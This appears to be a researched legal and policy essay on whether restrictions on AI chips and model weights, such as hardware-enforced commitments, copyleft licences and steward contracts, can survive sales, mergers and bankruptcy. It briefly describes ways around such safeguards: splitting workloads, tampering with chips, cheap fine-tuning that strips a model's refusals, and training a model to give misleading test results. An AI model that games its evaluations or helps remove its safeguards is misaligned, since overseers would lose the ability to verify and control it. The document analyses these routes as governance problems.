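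An easement survives a change of government because the land trust owns a property right. Nobody outside the government owned a right under the framework, so no steward could have kept it in force. Export rules also do little to restrict a sale from one American company to another, which is the sale that worries the developer in the example.

### Chips that enforce a commitment themselves

Robinson noticed in 2004 that sellers could build restrictions into digital products, so a legal ban on servitudes might make little difference. In *Property Without Law*, Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues say that contracts software carries out automatically can create new kinds of property right without the usual legal limits. The most developed proposal for building restrictions into AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which Petrie and colleagues described in a report for Britain's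 Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Their design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything outside, so it can monitor the data and instructions that go in and out. It can confirm facts about the chip's work to other people, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. It can also block work that breaks a rule. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys that the chip needs to prove its identity, and could also disable the chip permanently.

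#### Binding commitments

One use of the design resembles an easement with a fixed term. The owner commits the chips to rules for, say, four years, and the hardware prevents the owner from cancelling them early. The chips can prove to outsiders that the commitment is in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners renew well before the term ends, so that a failure to renew would warn everyone else while the old rules still applied.

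A buyer would receive chips with the rules already built in. The steward would not have to show that the buyer had agreed to the rules or known about them, and would not need a court to stop each forbidden training run. For the developer's 10,000 chips, this could solve the problem that defeated Johnson & Johnson, whose goods passed through intermediaries to a buyer who could claim not to have known about the restriction.

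That strength is also a reason for caution, because a chip applies the rule as programmed, while a court can interpret an unclear easement or adapt it when circumstances change. A binding commitment could keep a mistaken rule in place for the rest of the term. The proposal also allows arrangements in which several parties, possibly including a steward, must approve any change to the rules. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would again raise the question of what stops the owner and the steward from agreeing to weaken the restriction.

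Another option is an operating licence that expires unless an outside authority renews it. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off switch, since an owner could block a shutdown signal. If no one were left to renew the licence, the chips would stop working or fall back to a limited set of permitted uses, whereas an orphaned easement may go unenforced.

#### What the hardware cannot check

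The processor can only enforce rules about the computation itself. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. The processor can't detect whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A limit on the amount of training is much easier to program. So is a requirement that a model pass a particular automated test, although a developer might train the model to produce misleading results on that test.

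Owners could also try to split a forbidden project into permitted pieces. Some AI systems consist of several networks that each handle different inputs, and a chip running one of them might not detect that it is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a system this way would reduce its abilities, so stricter limits might compensate for the loophole. They also accept that some computing power will always be outside any such scheme.

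Owners could also physically tamper with the chips. Lexmark put a microchip on its discounted cartridges to prevent reuse, and the refilling companies found ways around it. When Lexmark sued one of them, patent law gave it no remedy for cartridges it had already sold. An AI chip that can train a valuable model would attract much more determined attackers, and the proposal is meant to resist even governments. A steward would probably want both the physical protection and a law against removing it.

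#### What has been built

Parts of the design already exist. Some AI chips support confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is using it and lets others verify certain facts about the chip's security. Researchers have used this to build a prototype that tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Large training runs would need confidential computing to work across several chips. It did not yet do so when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support this. Amazon was also working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

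The full system was still a proposal at that point. Its designers thought that strong physical protection and reliable ways to check complex work could take several years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore considers software and firmware changes, hardware added to existing equipment, and new chips. An early version might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. This could deter a company that expected inspections, but would do less against an owner who controlled the building and no longer cared about being caught.

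US legislative proposals have concentrated on the simpler task of locating chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips covered by export controls to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that had been diverted. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted computer, which usually shows only which country the chip is in. Location checks could help a government detect smuggling and a steward keep an accurate register, but they would not stop an owner in a permitted country from training any model it chose.

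A four-year commitment could cover much of a chip's commercial life, so its short term matters less than it would for a farm. The greater difficulty is that a restriction in the hardware binds whoever owns the existing chips but doesn't extend to their replacements. New managers who dislike it can leave the new chips unrestricted and wait for the old ones to become obsolete.

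## Could a restriction run with model weights?

A restriction on chips loses its force as the chips become obsolete. Model weights, however, are a file, and anyone who has it can keep copying it to new machines. Suppose the developer has a model that refuses to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and wants to stop every later holder of the weights from training that refusal away. The steward would need a right that applies to every copy of the weights. Copyright law already gives software authors a right of this kind, and some use it for a public purpose, much as landowners use easements.

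### How copyleft binds people who signed nothing

*Cultural Environmentalism and the Constructed Commons* (Van Houweling, 2007) compared conservation easements with the GNU General Public License (GPL). The programmer Richard Stallman and his charity, the Free Software Foundation, developed this licence in the late 1980s, and it covers thousands of programs, including the Linux operating system. It lets anyone copy, change and share a program, but anyone who shares a copy or a changed version must include the source code, which people can read and edit, and must let others use it on the same terms. Lawyers call this kind of licence copyleft.

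Suppose a student downloads a GPL program and gives it to a software company without passing on the licence. The company improves the program and sells it without the source code. The company made no agreement with the program's author, so the author could sue only the student for breach of contract. But the author has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the program, and having a copy gives the company none of those rights. The company needed permission, and the GPL was the only permission available. Because the company did not meet the GPL's conditions, the author can sue it for infringement. In practice, as Van Houweling puts it, the GPL's obligations run with the software.

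An easement takes rights away from a landowner, whereas the GPL grants permissions that people would otherwise lack. Van Houweling thinks this difference is smaller than it looks. Someone who buys a farm under an easement also gains rights, since they previously needed the owner's consent to walk on it, but they do not gain the right to build.

Copyleft also causes fewer notice problems. Land buyers expect to use their land freely unless the records show a limit. Copyright arises without registration, so anyone who comes across a program should assume that copying it is forbidden. A licence that relaxes this ban on certain terms surprises no one, provided the terms cover only what copyright already forbids.

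The Free Software Foundation went beyond that limit in a 2006 draft of a new version of the GPL, which let people run a program only if they did not bring certain patent lawsuits. American copyright law gives authors no exclusive right over running a program, and the Foundation narrowed the clause to modified versions in its next draft. An AI steward would face the same limit, because many of the harms it wants to prevent come from running a model, not copying it.

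The Foundation also asks contributors to its own programs to assign their copyrights to it, so that one body can enforce the licence. A single owner could also change the terms if they stopped making sense, which would probably be impossible for thousands of scattered contributors. The Foundation therefore resembles a land trust, except that it owns the copyright outright.

### Conditions and promises

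A copyright owner can sue for infringement over a broken license term only if the term is a condition, meaning that it limits the permission the license gives. If the term is a promise by the user, the owner can sue only that user, and only for breach of contract.

In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a company had copied files from free software for controlling model trains into its own product without the credits and notices that the licence required. The trial judge treated those requirements as promises, but a federal appeals court held that they were conditions, so breaking them could be copyright infringement. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite the case to show that copyright owners can enforce open-source terms, but warn that the rule covers only limits tied directly to the copyright.

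Another appeals court applied that restriction in MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment (2010). It held that players who used automated software in an online game broke the game's terms but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban on such software had no link to copying, adapting or distributing the game.

The wording of the developer's restriction would therefore matter even if copyright clearly protected the weights. A licence could let people copy and adapt the weights provided they do not train away the refusal. Retraining changes the weights, so this term concerns adaptation and has a good chance of counting as a condition. A term that forbids using the model to plan a coup concerns how people run it, so it looks more like the ban on automated play. A court might well treat it as a promise, which would not bind someone who got the weights from a friend.

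### Does anyone own a copyright in weights?

Copyleft works only if copying needs permission. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that copyright does not protect most model weights, which would leave nothing to license.

One of their reasons is that copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material a machine produces without creative human input. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human-author requirement in a case about an AI-generated picture. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights, because developers choose the training data and methods but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers.

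Their other reason is that copyright does not cover systems or methods of operation. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, takes the same view and traces the rule to an 1879 Supreme Court decision about a book on bookkeeping. The author's copyright covered his explanation of the system but did not stop anyone from using it. McCabe describes this as a deliberate choice that leaves useful methods open to competitors. The position in Europe may be similar. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that weights do not fit neatly into either copyright or the European right in databases.

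#### The arguments for protection

The best argument for copyright in weights is that they resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Few people can read object code either, but a federal appeals court held in 1983 that copyright protects it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer writes the original program by hand and a compiler merely translates it, whereas weights are not translated from anything a person wrote. Their reply is convincing for a model trained on text from across the internet, but less so for the final stage of training, in which staff might write thousands of sample refusals themselves. Even then, a court would have to find the staff's expression in the weights.

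A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, since the law can protect a creative compilation of material that other people own. But collecting almost everything available online involves little creative selection, and the model is not a copy of the collection. A copyright claim in the software that runs the weights would be safer, because people do write that software. It would not do much to restrict use of the weights, though, since anyone can run them with different software.

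Henderson and Lemley also consider a developer that writes its own text and trains the model to memorise it. Every copy of the weights would then arguably contain a copy of the text. They doubt that any developer would argue this, because copyright owners who sue AI companies make much the same argument about their own works.

#### Rulings since 2025

Two European courts have since ruled on that question. A Munich court held OpenAI responsible for reproducing song lyrics. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the decision as directly contradicting a recent British one on model weights. In the British case, the High Court rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge found that the model did not store the photographs.

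Both cases concern other people's works, and no court seems to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in its own weights. The Munich ruling makes the memorised text a more plausible device in Germany. But the developer would own a copyright only in the text, and someone who lawfully obtained the weights could try to train the text out of them.

A developer might instead attach conditions to any training data it owns. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending copyleft from training data to the models trained on it. This also depends on training needing the copyright owner's permission. In 2025 two federal trial judges in California held that training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use, which needs no permission, although one of them relied on a lack of evidence that the training had harmed the market for the books. A Delaware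 judge rejected the same defence in a case about legal summaries, and that case is on appeal. If the California view prevails, other developers could train on the data without following its conditions.

### What a contract can still do

Without a copyright, the developer can still make people agree to a contract before they download the weights. American courts usually enforce such terms if users had reasonable notice of them. But released weights soon reach people who never agreed to the contract. Henderson and Lemley found that users regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing.

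A contract may also conflict with federal copyright law, which overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about when this rule overrides a contract. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence for a telephone directory on CD-ROM, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties and so is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts have followed this decision. More recently, courts in some parts of the country, including New York, have been more willing to strike down contracts that would recreate copyright protection where the law provides none.

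The court in ProCD upheld the contract because it did not bind strangers, which creates a difficulty for any restriction meant to run with weights. The closer a steward came to binding every later holder, the more the restriction would resemble a copyright, and the easier it would be to challenge. A state law creating an easement over weights might face the same objection, at least if the restriction covered copying. Congress could avoid the objection by passing a federal law, whereas for land the states could solve the problem themselves.

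A ban on a particular harmful use is more likely to be enforceable than a ban on copying, because copyright does not regulate such uses. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts might enforce some narrow terms of this kind. McCabe is mainly worried about contracts that give one company exclusive control over what a model has learned, and a steward's restriction need not do that.

### Secret weights

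Trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because it is secret, also protects the weights while the developer keeps them private. In the United States, it can apply to some people who signed no agreement. If an employee sells the weights in breach of a duty of secrecy, a buyer who knows of the breach can be liable for using them. As in the English ship cases, much depends on what the buyer knew.

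But the protection belongs to whoever owns the secret. The developer can use it against a thief, but the steward can't use it to stop a new owner who buys the weights honestly and wants to retrain them. To do that, the steward needs a contract with the owner.

Trade secret protection lasts only while the information stays secret, and it does not stop others from finding the same information independently, according to *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights*, a study of European health systems. Trade secret law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product. Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear whether this covers training a new model on an old one's answers.

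Publishing the weights permanently ends their secrecy, so a company that expects to rely on secrecy cannot offer them for download, even under a strict licence. Keeping the weights private also lets the developer cut off a customer who breaks the rules. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. OpenAI could do this without anyone deciding who owned the weights, because it had never handed them over.

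### Use restrictions in practice

For several years, developers have attached conditions to the weights they release. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers let others use their models only for appropriate purposes, and enforce this through claims for breach of contract or infringement. The resulting licences typically ban uses such as harassment, disinformation and breaking the law.

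McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and more than a million had none. Of the licensed models, 12.1% (about 79,000) had a licence with behavioural restrictions, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. An earlier study found that the share with behavioural restrictions rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Their share may have fallen since, or the two studies may have counted different sets of models.

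The researchers also ran a website where developers could build a licence from standard clauses. It produced more than 300 licences in 14 months. Standard wording could help AI licences avoid some of the confusion that varied easement deeds have caused, but a clear clause is of little use if nobody can detect violations. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". A land trust can visit the land each year, but a developer that has released its weights may not know where the copies are.

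Nobody has tested these licences properly in court. By late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people were openly using image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people, which the licences generally prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that offered this service, but a public official can enforce the law without relying on a licence. Henderson and Lemley suspect developers have not sued because their legal case is weak. They do not think the cost of litigation explains it, since some of the developers are among the largest companies in the world.

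Meta quickly lost control of its Llama model. In March 2023 it sent copyright notices asking websites to remove unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Later versions came with a policy that banned military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models anyway. It concludes that governments should worry more about who can get the weights than about the licence terms, because nobody can recall weights after their release. A court order against one user would leave every other copy in circulation.

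A few of these failures might have ended differently if an outside body had been responsible for acting on them. A developer has commercial reasons not to sue its own users, and a licence that depends on the developer being willing to enforce it gives no protection once a new owner loses interest.

### CAITE, a possible land trust for licences

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed such a body in *Science* in 2023, as part of a plan called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). Schmit and Wagner explain the plan in *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023). Developers would release models and training data under a copyleft licence that required users to follow ethical rules, such as labelling fake videos or reporting bias. They would also give their enforcement rights to a single, partly governmental organisation, which could fine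 people who broke the rules, publish guidance, recall harmful models and reward those who reported violations.

The plan borrows from patent trolls, unpopular businesses that buy other people's patents and make money by suing anyone who infringes them. Schmit and Wagner want a "troll for good" that uses the same incentive to protect the public. A commenter on *How to troll for good leveraging IP for AI governance*, a forum post about the paper, doubted that the plan would restrain the largest companies and feared it would mainly hurt start-ups.

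CAITE comes closer to a land trust than any other proposal described here. The enforcing body would not own or run the models, but it could act against people who had never dealt with it. A developer would give up the power to ignore breaches, as the farmer did by granting the easement. The main difference is that an easement protects the purpose written into its deed, whereas a community of developers and other affected people would revise CAITE's standards as new risks appeared. Revisable standards suit a fast-moving technology but make the restriction less secure. If companies that wanted weaker rules came to dominate the community, they could relax the standards for every model at once.

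*A viral license for AI safety*, an earlier proposal by Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak, considers a similar choice. GPL programs often come with a clause that lets users follow any later version of the licence. A stricter AI licence could require everyone to follow the latest version, which would bring in safety measures invented later. Vendrov and Kozak expect many developers to refuse rules they had not seen, perhaps so many that the licence would fail.

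CAITE also has two legal problems. First, if copyright does not protect weights, developers have few rights in them to assign, although they could still assign rights in their code and some of their data. Second, under American law, only the owner of an exclusive right under copyright can sue for infringement, so a developer cannot transfer the power to sue by itself. It would have to assign part of the copyright, as contributors to the Free Software Foundation do.

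Legislation could supply the missing right, as it did for easements. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 is a small step in this direction. It requires makers of certain AI systems to include hidden labels in the content the systems generate, and to require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add them. If a licensee removes that ability, the maker must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system. Because this duty is statutory, it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns a copyright. Henderson and Lemley would go further and have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, without relying on private licences. That would be simpler for harms that a legislature can define in advance, but it would give a developer no way to make a stricter commitment of its own.

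### Which later models would the restriction cover?

Even a perfect legal right needs something to attach to. The farmer's 200 acres stay in the same place, so a surveyor can still find their boundaries a century later. A restriction on one particular set of weights would be easy to write but almost useless, because people change weights all the time.

Suppose the developer places its restriction on a model called Original, forbidding anyone to train away the refusal. Within two years, four other models exist:

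- Tuned. A buyer gives Original some extra training on a small set of new examples, a process called fine-tuning, and it stops refusing.
- Merged. A hobbyist averages Original's weights with those of an unrestricted model of the same design.
- Distilled. A competitor puts a million questions to Original and trains a new model on the answers.
- Successor. The developer trains a more capable model from scratch, without using Original's weights or answers.

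The table compares four ways of wording the restriction. It assumes that a court would enforce each one.

| What the restriction covers | Tuned | Merged | Distilled | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's exact file | No | No | No | No |
| Original and any model made by changing or combining its weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| All of those, plus any model trained on their answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
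| Every advanced model that the developer trains | No | No | No | Yes |

#### The exact file

A steward could identify Original's file by a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. A perfect copy would have the same fingerprint, but changing a single number out of billions would produce a different one, so the buyer who made Tuned would be free of the restriction after the first step of training.

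#### Changed and combined weights

The second wording fixes this by covering models made from Original's weights, of which Tuned is the clearest case. It is the closest to the GPL, which also covers changed versions of a program. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's service removed a ChatGPT model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident. A fair restriction might therefore require the owner of a model like Tuned to test it and repair the refusal, but treat only deliberate removal as a serious breach.

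Merged is harder. If one weight is 0.40 in Original and 0.20 in the other model, the average is 0.30, a number found in neither. Now suppose other people average Merged with further unrestricted models, always in equal parts. After *n* rounds in total, Original's share of the result is:

(½)ⁿ

After five rounds of merging, Original's share is about 3%. If the restriction had no minimum share, it would eventually cover a vast number of models that contained almost nothing from Original. If the minimum were 10%, four rounds would be enough to escape the restriction, since the share would then be 6.25%. The steward could test whether a merged model still behaves like Original, but behaviour is much harder to measure than acreage.

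#### Models trained on the answers

Distilled contains none of Original's weights, so the steward needs the third wording to cover it. Several companies have used such terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's output to improve other language models, but Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* for a protein-design model defines output to include anything a user elicits from the model "directly or indirectly", and separately defines works derived from that output.

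This wording is the hardest to enforce against strangers. The developer almost certainly has no copyright in the answers, and many AI companies assign any rights they do have in answers to users. If a user posts Original's answers online and the competitor collects them from there, the competitor has not agreed to the clause. A company could also violate the clause by accident, because it may not know which model wrote the web text it trains on.

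A broad ban on training competing models could also make the copyright unenforceable. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a copyright because its licence forbade customers to make competing software for 99 years. A steward would be safer letting others train models on Original's answers, on condition that those models keep the same refusal.

A model can derive from more than one earlier model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca by starting from Llama's weights and training them on answers from an OpenAI model. Under the second wording, a restriction on Llama would cover Alpaca, but one on the OpenAI model would not. Under the third, both restrictions would cover Alpaca, and they might conflict. Van Houweling describes the same problem with copyleft, where two licences that each require their own terms can make it impossible to combine the works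 they cover.

#### The successor

None of the first three wordings covers Successor, which may matter most. If Successor is much better than Original, customers will switch to it, and the restriction on Original will apply to a model that hardly anyone uses.

Copyleft has started to face a similar problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that AI systems can now rewrite a GPL program as new code that does the same job, and that the new code's owner can release it under any licence. Copyleft was effective partly because rewriting a large program used to cost more than obeying the licence. A restriction on weights likewise constrains an owner only while it is cheaper to keep the old model, with its refusal, than to build a new one without it.

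The fourth wording covers Successor by binding the developer instead of the weights. The duty would apply to every advanced model the company trained, so the steward would not have to prove where a model came from. But it would not cover Tuned, Merged and Distilled, which other people made, so it would have to be combined with one of the other wordings. It would also be an ordinary promise by a company, which would not bind strangers as copyright might. If another company bought the developer's weights and data and took on its research staff, that company could train Successor without being bound by the promise.

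## Would such a restriction survive a sale, a merger or a bankruptcy?

Suppose the developer signs a contract with a steward and promises never to remove Original's refusal to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Five years later the developer is short of money, and its board looks for a buyer. Whether the promise survives depends largely on what the buyer acquires and how. This section assumes that a company can own, license and pledge model weights like other property, although the law on this is unsettled.

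### A sale of shares

If an investor buys all the developer's shares, the contract stays in force, because the company that made the promise still exists and still has the model. If the company starts training the model to stop refusing, the steward can sue and ask for an injunction.

But the investor can now replace the directors, and the new directors can ask the steward for a release. The two parties to a contract can normally end it by agreement, so the promise holds only while the steward is willing to say no. Suppose dropping the refusal would bring in $200 million of new business. The investor could offer the steward $50 million and still gain $150 million. It could also lobby the steward's board members one by one, as the buyer of the 2,000-acre ranch did.

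The contract can prepare for a change of control, in which someone new takes control of a company but the company still owns its assets. It can require the developer to notify the steward in advance and the new parent company to sign the promise too. Without that signature, the parent could move the research staff to a sister company and train a successor model there that never refuses.

### A merger

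In an ordinary merger, one company absorbs another and takes on its contracts and debts. A company that absorbs the developer is therefore bound by the developer's promise to the steward, as if it had signed the contract itself.

Buyers often instead set up an empty subsidiary and merge it into the developer, which survives as a subsidiary of the buyer. The promise then binds the developer but not its new parent, much as in a share sale. A clause that forbids the developer to assign the contract without the steward's consent may not cover such a merger. In 2013 a Delaware court held that Roche had not caused an assignment when it bought a diagnostics company in this way. The steward's contract should therefore explicitly mention mergers and changes of control.

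A promise that covers every advanced model the company trains makes this structure even more attractive, because after an ordinary merger the promise might extend to the buyer's own models.

### A sale of the model alone

The developer could instead sell the weights and keep the company. Someone who buys a company's assets does not normally take on its contracts unless they agree to. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the buyer is really the old business under a new name, but these would not cover an ordinary competitor.

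The steward has the best chance of protecting the restriction before the sale closes. If the contract forbids the developer to sell to anyone who has not signed the same promise, the steward can ask a court to stop the sale. After the sale, the steward can sue the developer for damages or, if the buyer knew about the contract, sue the buyer for interfering with it. Neither claim reliably leads to a court order against retraining the model, and a developer that has sold its only valuable model may have little left to pay damages with.

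### Foreclosure by a lender

If the developer borrowed against the model before signing with the steward and then stops repaying, the lender can sell the model to a buyer who does not have to honour the steward's contract. To prevent this, the steward needs the lender to agree that the lender's rights rank behind the restriction, as with a mortgaged farm. The lender may want a higher interest rate for agreeing, because a restricted model could sell for less.

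Signing before the lender arrives does not protect a steward who has only a contract, because the lender takes a right in the model itself, while the steward has a right only against the developer. The steward would be in a much stronger position with an interest in the model, registered before the lender's.

### Seizure or compulsory purchase by a government

When the US government takes private property for public use, it does not have to compensate everyone the taking harms. In 1918 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy some of that steel at a low price, and could no longer do so. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused it compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A steward with only a contract would probably also get no compensation if the government took the property the contract restricted.

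A steward with a property interest could claim part of the payment, but usually couldn't preserve the restriction. Federal law lets the US government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, and the owner can claim only money. The government could also copy a model's weights and remove the refusal from the copy, leaving the developer's version unchanged.

When the government seizes property for a crime, it generally takes only what the offender owned, so other people can ask the court to recognise their interests in the property. Ordinary creditors of the offender cannot, and a steward with only a contract would probably count as one. None of these rules would restrain a foreign government that seized the weights and ignored American courts.

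### What happens in bankruptcy

A company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States usually keeps running its business under a court's supervision. It gains the power to reject contracts and to sell its assets free of other people's rights, and both powers threaten the steward.

#### Rejecting the contract

Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the debtor reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. The steward's contract would probably qualify if the steward still had duties under it, such as testing the model every year. Courts usually approve a rejection that makes business sense.

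The law treats rejection as a breach that happened just before the bankruptcy, so the steward becomes an unsecured creditor. If the contract sets damages at $100 million and unsecured creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar, the steward gets $10 million. If the contract doesn't set damages, the steward may get almost nothing, because it loses no money when a model stops refusing.

The Supreme Court limited the effect of rejection in Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology (2019). Tempnology, a clothing company, had licensed Mission to use its trademarks. It filed for bankruptcy, rejected the contract and argued that Mission could no longer use the trademarks. The Court disagreed by eight votes to one. It held that rejection is only a breach of contract, and a company that breaches a contract does not get back the rights it has already granted. The Court gave the example of a dealer that leases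 a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. After rejection, the dealer can stop servicing the photocopier but cannot take it back while the firm keeps paying.

The steward's main right depends on the developer continuing to keep a promise, so it looks more like the servicing than the photocopier. A licence to run tests on the model would look more like the photocopier. The steward might therefore still have the right to test the model after losing the power to protect it.

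Section 365(n) may offer a way around this. It lets a licensee of a patent, copyright or trade secret keep the licence after the bankrupt licensor rejects the contract, and enforce any exclusive rights in it, but not the licensor's other promises. A steward could take an exclusive licence to make versions of Original without the refusal, and never use the licence. The developer would then have given away the right to make such versions, rather than only promising not to make them. This is untested, and a court might treat the licence as an ordinary promise. The arrangement also works only if copyright or trade secret law protects the weights.

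The steward has another argument if the developer comes out of bankruptcy still owning the model. In a 1994 case, a carpet company had a right to an injunction against a former employee who had promised not to compete, and a federal appeals court held that this right was not a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. The steward could say the same of its own right to an injunction, since money cannot replace the refusal. But this argument would not work against someone who bought the model.

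#### Selling free and clear

Most buyers want a free-and-clear sale, which strips other parties' interests from the asset. Section 363(f) allows one if any of these conditions holds:

- Other law would let the debtor sell the property free of the interest.
- The person who holds the interest consents.
- The interest is a lien, and the price is higher than the value of all the liens on the property.
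- There is a genuine dispute about whether the interest is valid.
- A court could make the holder accept money instead.

Courts have applied this power broadly. American Airlines bought most of the assets of TWA, a bankrupt airline that had promised travel vouchers to flight attendants to settle a discrimination case. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that American did not have to honour the vouchers, partly because the attendants could accept money instead.

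Restrictions on land have fared better in bankruptcy. In a 1994 case, a trustee wanted to sell an Indiana lot free of a covenant that limited it to residential use. A federal appeals court refused to allow this because state law entitled the neighbours to an injunction, and they did not have to accept money instead. A steward with a property interest in the model could make the same argument, but it would be harder to make if the steward's contract set damages of $100 million for a breach. A fixed sum helps deter the developer while it is solvent, but it also suggests that money is an adequate substitute for enforcing the restriction.

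The steward must also object to a bankruptcy sale in time. In the bankruptcy of Qualitech Steel, a tenant with a ten-year lease knew about a proposed sale of the land and did not object. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the sale had ended the lease.

Courts generally won't enforce a clause that takes property from a debtor because it is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, so a clause that gives the steward the model if the developer goes bankrupt would probably fail. A clause that takes effect when someone removes the model's refusal is safer.

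### Two promises about data that met a bankruptcy

No court seems to have ruled on a bankrupt AI developer's promise to keep a safeguard. The closest cases concern companies that made promises about their customers' data and then tried to sell it.

#### Toysmart

From September 1999, the online toy shop Toysmart told customers that it would never share their information with third parties. The next year it ran into financial trouble and offered its customer list for sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in July 2000 for deceiving customers.

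The two sides settled within weeks. Under the terms the FTC announced, Toysmart could sell the list only with its whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to follow the privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' consent before using the old data in new ways. If the court approved neither such a sale nor a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Orson Swindle, one of the dissenters, wrote that "'never' really means never" and objected that the settlement still allowed a sale to a third party.

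The judge put off a decision until a buyer acceptable to the creditors came forward, according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports that a Disney subsidiary, which owned 60% of Toysmart, agreed in January 2001 to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

Toysmart's customers got what it had promised them only because a rich shareholder paid for it. A steward could try to buy Original in the same way, but it might have to outbid companies willing to pay billions. The FTC was able to sue Toysmart because it had misled consumers. The FTC might have a similar case if the developer had advertised the refusal, but its case would be weaker if the developer had only made a private promise to a steward.

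#### 23andMe

In 2005 Congress added a rule for cases like Toysmart's. If a debtor's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information, any sale of it must be consistent with the policy, or the court and an independent privacy ombudsman must review the sale. The rule covers only personal information, so it would not protect a promise about a model's behaviour.

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Since 2007, its privacy statement had said that the company might sell their information as part of a sale of the business, and that the statement would still apply under the new owner. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to make the purchase, was the highest bidder at $305 million.

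More than 30 states objected at first, and five continued to oppose the sale. Their laws required a genetic testing company to get each customer's separate consent before it transferred genetic data to someone else. 23andMe had anticipated this objection and planned to move the data and other assets to a new subsidiary, then sell that subsidiary to TTAM. California's lawyer told the judge that "it has always been a sale of DNA to a third party", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

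Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) quotes his view that the deal sold customer data "only in a technical sense". In *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), he explained that a subsidiary was not a third party for this purpose, because the transfer kept the business going and did not harm customers. The second step also needed no consent, because the state laws did not regulate who owned a testing company.

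Walsh also had a practical reason. TTAM could have become the owner through a reorganisation plan that moved no data. 23andMe estimated that this would cost at least $20 million more, and customers would have lost the extra privacy terms TTAM had offered. Those terms included a permanent right to delete data, a ban on sharing it with insurers, and limits on future sales and mergers. The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, had recommended asking every customer for consent. Walsh thought requiring this would only push the parties towards the plan.

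California failed to stop the sale while it appealed. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reports that a district judge doubted the state had standing. The Eighth Circuit then refused to delay the sale, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*. In October, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) announced a settlement over a 2023 data breach. The settlement, which still needed court approval at the time, preserves customers' right to ask for deletion.

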